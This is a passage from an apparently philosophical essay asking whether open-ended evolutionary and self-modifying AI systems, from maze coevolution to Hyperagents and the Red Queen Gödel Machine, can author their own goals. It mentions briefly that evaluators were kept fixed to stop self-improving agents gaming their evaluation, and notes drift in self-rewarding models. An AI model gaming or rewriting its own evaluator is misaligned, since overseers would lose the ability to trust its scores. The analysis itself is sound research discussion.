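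The answer depends largely on how demanding the standard for autonomy is. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish constitutive autonomy, in which a system sustains itself, from behavioural autonomy, which requires only stable or flexible interaction with the world. On a strict reading, a system either has constitutive autonomy or lacks it, and practically every evolved controller lacks it. But Froese and his colleagues agree with Boden that autonomy in general has several dimensions and is a matter of degree. In Boden's view, an individual is more autonomous the more its behaviour comes from inner mechanisms that it generated itself, that respond to the situation and that it can modify in the light of wider concerns. A system could have some autonomy in this sense without being alive.

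### When the members set the test

The best argument that the system has goals of its own comes from coevolution. In minimal criterion coevolution, the designers wrote the rule that some current solver must get through a new maze, but they didn't specify which mazes satisfy it. That depends on which solvers have evolved, and their evolution depended on earlier mazes.

A club that admits anyone a current member vouches for works in a similar way. Its founders wrote the rule, but a century later the club's character owes more to its members than to them. If the members deserve credit for what the club has become, perhaps the mazes and solvers deserve credit for what a run becomes.

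The comparison leaves out that the club's members consider each applicant and decide whether to vouch for them. A solver only moves through a maze, and the program records whether it reached the exit. The solvers therefore determine what can pass without deciding anything. Dependence on history doesn't make this a decision, since a river's course also depends on where it flowed before.

Moreover, the members decide only the challenges, so even if the solvers could refuse a maze, they would be helping to author the mazes, not the goal.

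### Three conditions

A weaker standard than life, but a stronger one than being a cause, would ask three things of a system that authors its goals:

1. It makes a difference to which goals survive. If the system had been in another state, other goals would have survived.
2. It guides the choice, favouring some goals over others by a standard that belongs to it.
3. It can revise the result, changing or dropping a goal because of how that goal turned out.

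In three of the four algorithms below, the goal never varies. For these, the table shows whether whatever does vary meets the conditions, which is a more generous test.

| Algorithm | What varies | Does the system make a difference? | Does it guide the choice? | Can it revise the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search with a minimal criterion | Behaviours | Yes, through its archive | By the designers' novelty formula | No |
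| Minimal criterion coevolution | Mazes and solvers | Yes, each population tests the other | No | No, it removes the oldest |
| POET | Courses and walkers | Yes, through walkers' scores | By the designers' score limits and novelty formula | Walkers, but not courses |
| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks and their rewards | Yes, through successes and failures | By a language model's idea of what is interesting | Yes, for tasks the robot fails |

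All four make a difference, which shows how easy that condition is to meet. Even a pile of sand meets it, because the pile affects where the next grain comes to rest.

Novelty search favors different behaviors as the run adds to the archive. But the designers set both the formula that measures novelty and the minimal criterion, and neither changes during the run.

Minimal criterion coevolution has less guidance because it doesn't rank the mazes that pass, and it drops old mazes regardless of how many new kinds they led to.

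How POET ranks novelty and limits difficulty depends on what happens during a run, but the rules for both stay fixed throughout. Training and transfer change the walkers extensively, but no part of the system revises the reward formula or a course that turns out to be useless.

OMNI-EPIC is the only one of the four that can revise a goal. When a robot fails a task, the language model may simplify the world or rewrite the reward. In one run, after the robot failed to cross terrain with obstacles, the model proposed a course with fewer obstacles and the same objective. That changed only the challenge, but a rewritten reward can change the goal as well.

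The standard that guides these choices comes from human writing. It could still be the system's own, since people also learn from others what is interesting. But people can come to find their teachers' interests dull, whereas the model's weights and instructions stay fixed during an OMNI-EPIC run, so nothing the robots do can change its standard. The system can revise a task, but it doesn't reconsider the reward once a robot has learned the task.

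### Agents that rewrite their own code

The obvious remedy is to let the system rewrite the rules. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) partly does this with coding agents that edit their own software. The language model stays fixed, but an agent can change the program around it, including its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. The agent reads the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes the new code, which becomes a new agent.

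The rule for entering the archive is a minimal criterion. A new agent has to run and still be able to edit code, but it can score worse than its parent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent. That chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, so the agents that pass are still selected partly by score.

In 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Two of this agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A rule that admitted only improvements would have ended that lineage, so the lenient test was important to this result.

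The test is also unusually connected to survival, because an agent that can't edit code can't produce another agent. This requirement follows from how the agents reproduce, as with the self-copying programs and unlike a colour threshold in Chromaria. If any goal in the system belongs to the agents under the Sussex account, it is probably to stay able to edit code rather than to do well on the benchmark.

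But the agents have no influence over what counts as doing well. Zhang and colleagues fixed the language model, how the archive is maintained and how parents are chosen, and the score comes from benchmarks that people wrote. The agents invented finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best, but these, like a walker's jump, are new ways to reach a goal that people had already set.

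The successor system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), can rewrite more of itself. Each program combines an agent that does tasks with another that rewrites both agents, so the procedure for making improvements can improve too. The evaluator, the task data and the language model stay fixed, partly for safety and partly to stop the system from gaming its evaluation. The method for choosing parents is also fixed in the main experiments, but one further experiment let the agents rewrite it.

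In that experiment the system began by choosing parents at random. In all five runs, it soon replaced this with a rule that adds a bonus for agents that have had few children:

bonus = *w* × √[ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)]

Here *n* is the number of children the agent has had, *N* is the total for all agents, and *w* is a weight. If *w* is 1 and there are 20 children in total, an agent with no children gets a bonus of about 1.74, and an agent with nine gets about 0.55. The rule is a variant of a well-known method for balancing trying new options against using what already works.

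| How the system chooses parents | Median test score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 |
| By a rule the agents rewrite | 0.491 |
| By the researchers' rule | 0.532 |

The experiment shows that a system can rewrite a rule about who reproduces, but not that the rewritten rule helped, because the differences aren't statistically significant. The new rule is unlikely to be due to chance, since the runs agreed, but this textbook method was very probably in the language model's training data. The agents were also still using the rule to raise a score whose definition they couldn't change.

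*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agents produced by four methods of this kind, including Hyperagents. Each agent solved some tasks that its starting version had failed in all eight attempts, but failed all eight attempts at others that the starting version had sometimes solved. In one case, Hyperagents raised the average success rate by 5.2 points but lost ten tasks of the second kind. An agent might notice these losses in its logs, but it can't give them more weight in its score while the evaluator is out of its reach. The same experiments support lenient admission as a search method, since stricter rules sometimes discarded useful versions, but they give no reason to think that leniency gives the agents control over their purpose.

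### Changing the evaluator

Zong and colleagues describe a further stage, which they call meta co-evolution, where agents and their surroundings evolve together and also revise the mechanism by which they evolve. They write it in two steps:

Ω(new) = Γ(*S*, Ω, τ)

*S*(new) = Ω(new)(*S*, τ)

*S* stands for the agents and their environment, τ for the record of what has happened, and Ω for the mechanism that turns one generation into the next. Γ is the process that revises Ω, and the system itself is supposed to generate Γ.

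The mechanism covers five decisions: what evolves, when, how, where, and how to evaluate the result. Only the last bears directly on goals. A system could revise the other four indefinitely and become very good at pursuing a goal that people chose for it. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that little existing work fits their definition, and they count Hyperagents as a precursor because it revises its own machinery but has no set of coevolving parts underneath.

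In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), one agent edits the procedure another process uses to search for solutions, but leaves the evaluator unchanged. It can change how the search selects candidates, and in some versions it can rewrite the goal for the next working session. For the agent that receives it, the new goal is still an instruction from elsewhere, like the signal from the circuit in the other room.

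The system that Zong and colleagues place closest to their final stage does change its evaluators. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved two kinds of agents together, some that write scientific papers and others that review them. During each period of the run, one reviewer judges all the writers while rival reviewers evolve. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current reviewer if it does better on a fixed set of papers that people had already accepted or rejected. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, since writers that scored well with it may not score well with the new one.

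A separate panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers by writers that evolved in this way, compared with 21.8 per cent for a baseline whose reviewer never changed. The system's own output also affects the standard, because papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. This corrected the reviewers' tendency to be too lenient towards papers written by AI.

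So the test changes during the run, for reasons that arise during it. This satisfies the condition of revision much better than OMNI-EPIC does. But the human decisions that anchor the choice of reviewer stay fixed, as does the scoring code, so humans still set the final standard. Iacob and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep the reviewers reliable and guard against the drift that researchers have seen in models that reward themselves.

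A system can't gain goals of its own just by rewriting its test, with or without an anchor. A maze program could, for example, replace its test with a randomly generated one every hundred generations. No fixed criterion would remain, and the designers could hardly predict what would count as success. But the program would have even less control over its goals than before, because nothing would guide the revisions.

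If something does guide them, we can ask where that standard came from and whether the system can revise it too. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that adding a higher level to improve each fixed level leads to an infinite regress. They avoid it by letting one program edit its own improvement procedure, but they note that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective. People have fixed boundaries too, and nobody chose the first standards they used to judge anything. We therefore can't reasonably demand that a system revise everything before any goal can be its own. It needs some standard that matters to it and that it can use to revise the rest.

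It isn't clear that removing the human anchor would give the system a standard of its own. Writers and reviewers could end up with empty papers that every reviewer accepts, just as mazes and solvers could end up with straight corridors. The run would have failed by human standards, but no part of the system would be worse off. It would be a failure by the system's own standard only if the quality of the papers affected whether the writers and reviewers could keep themselves going.
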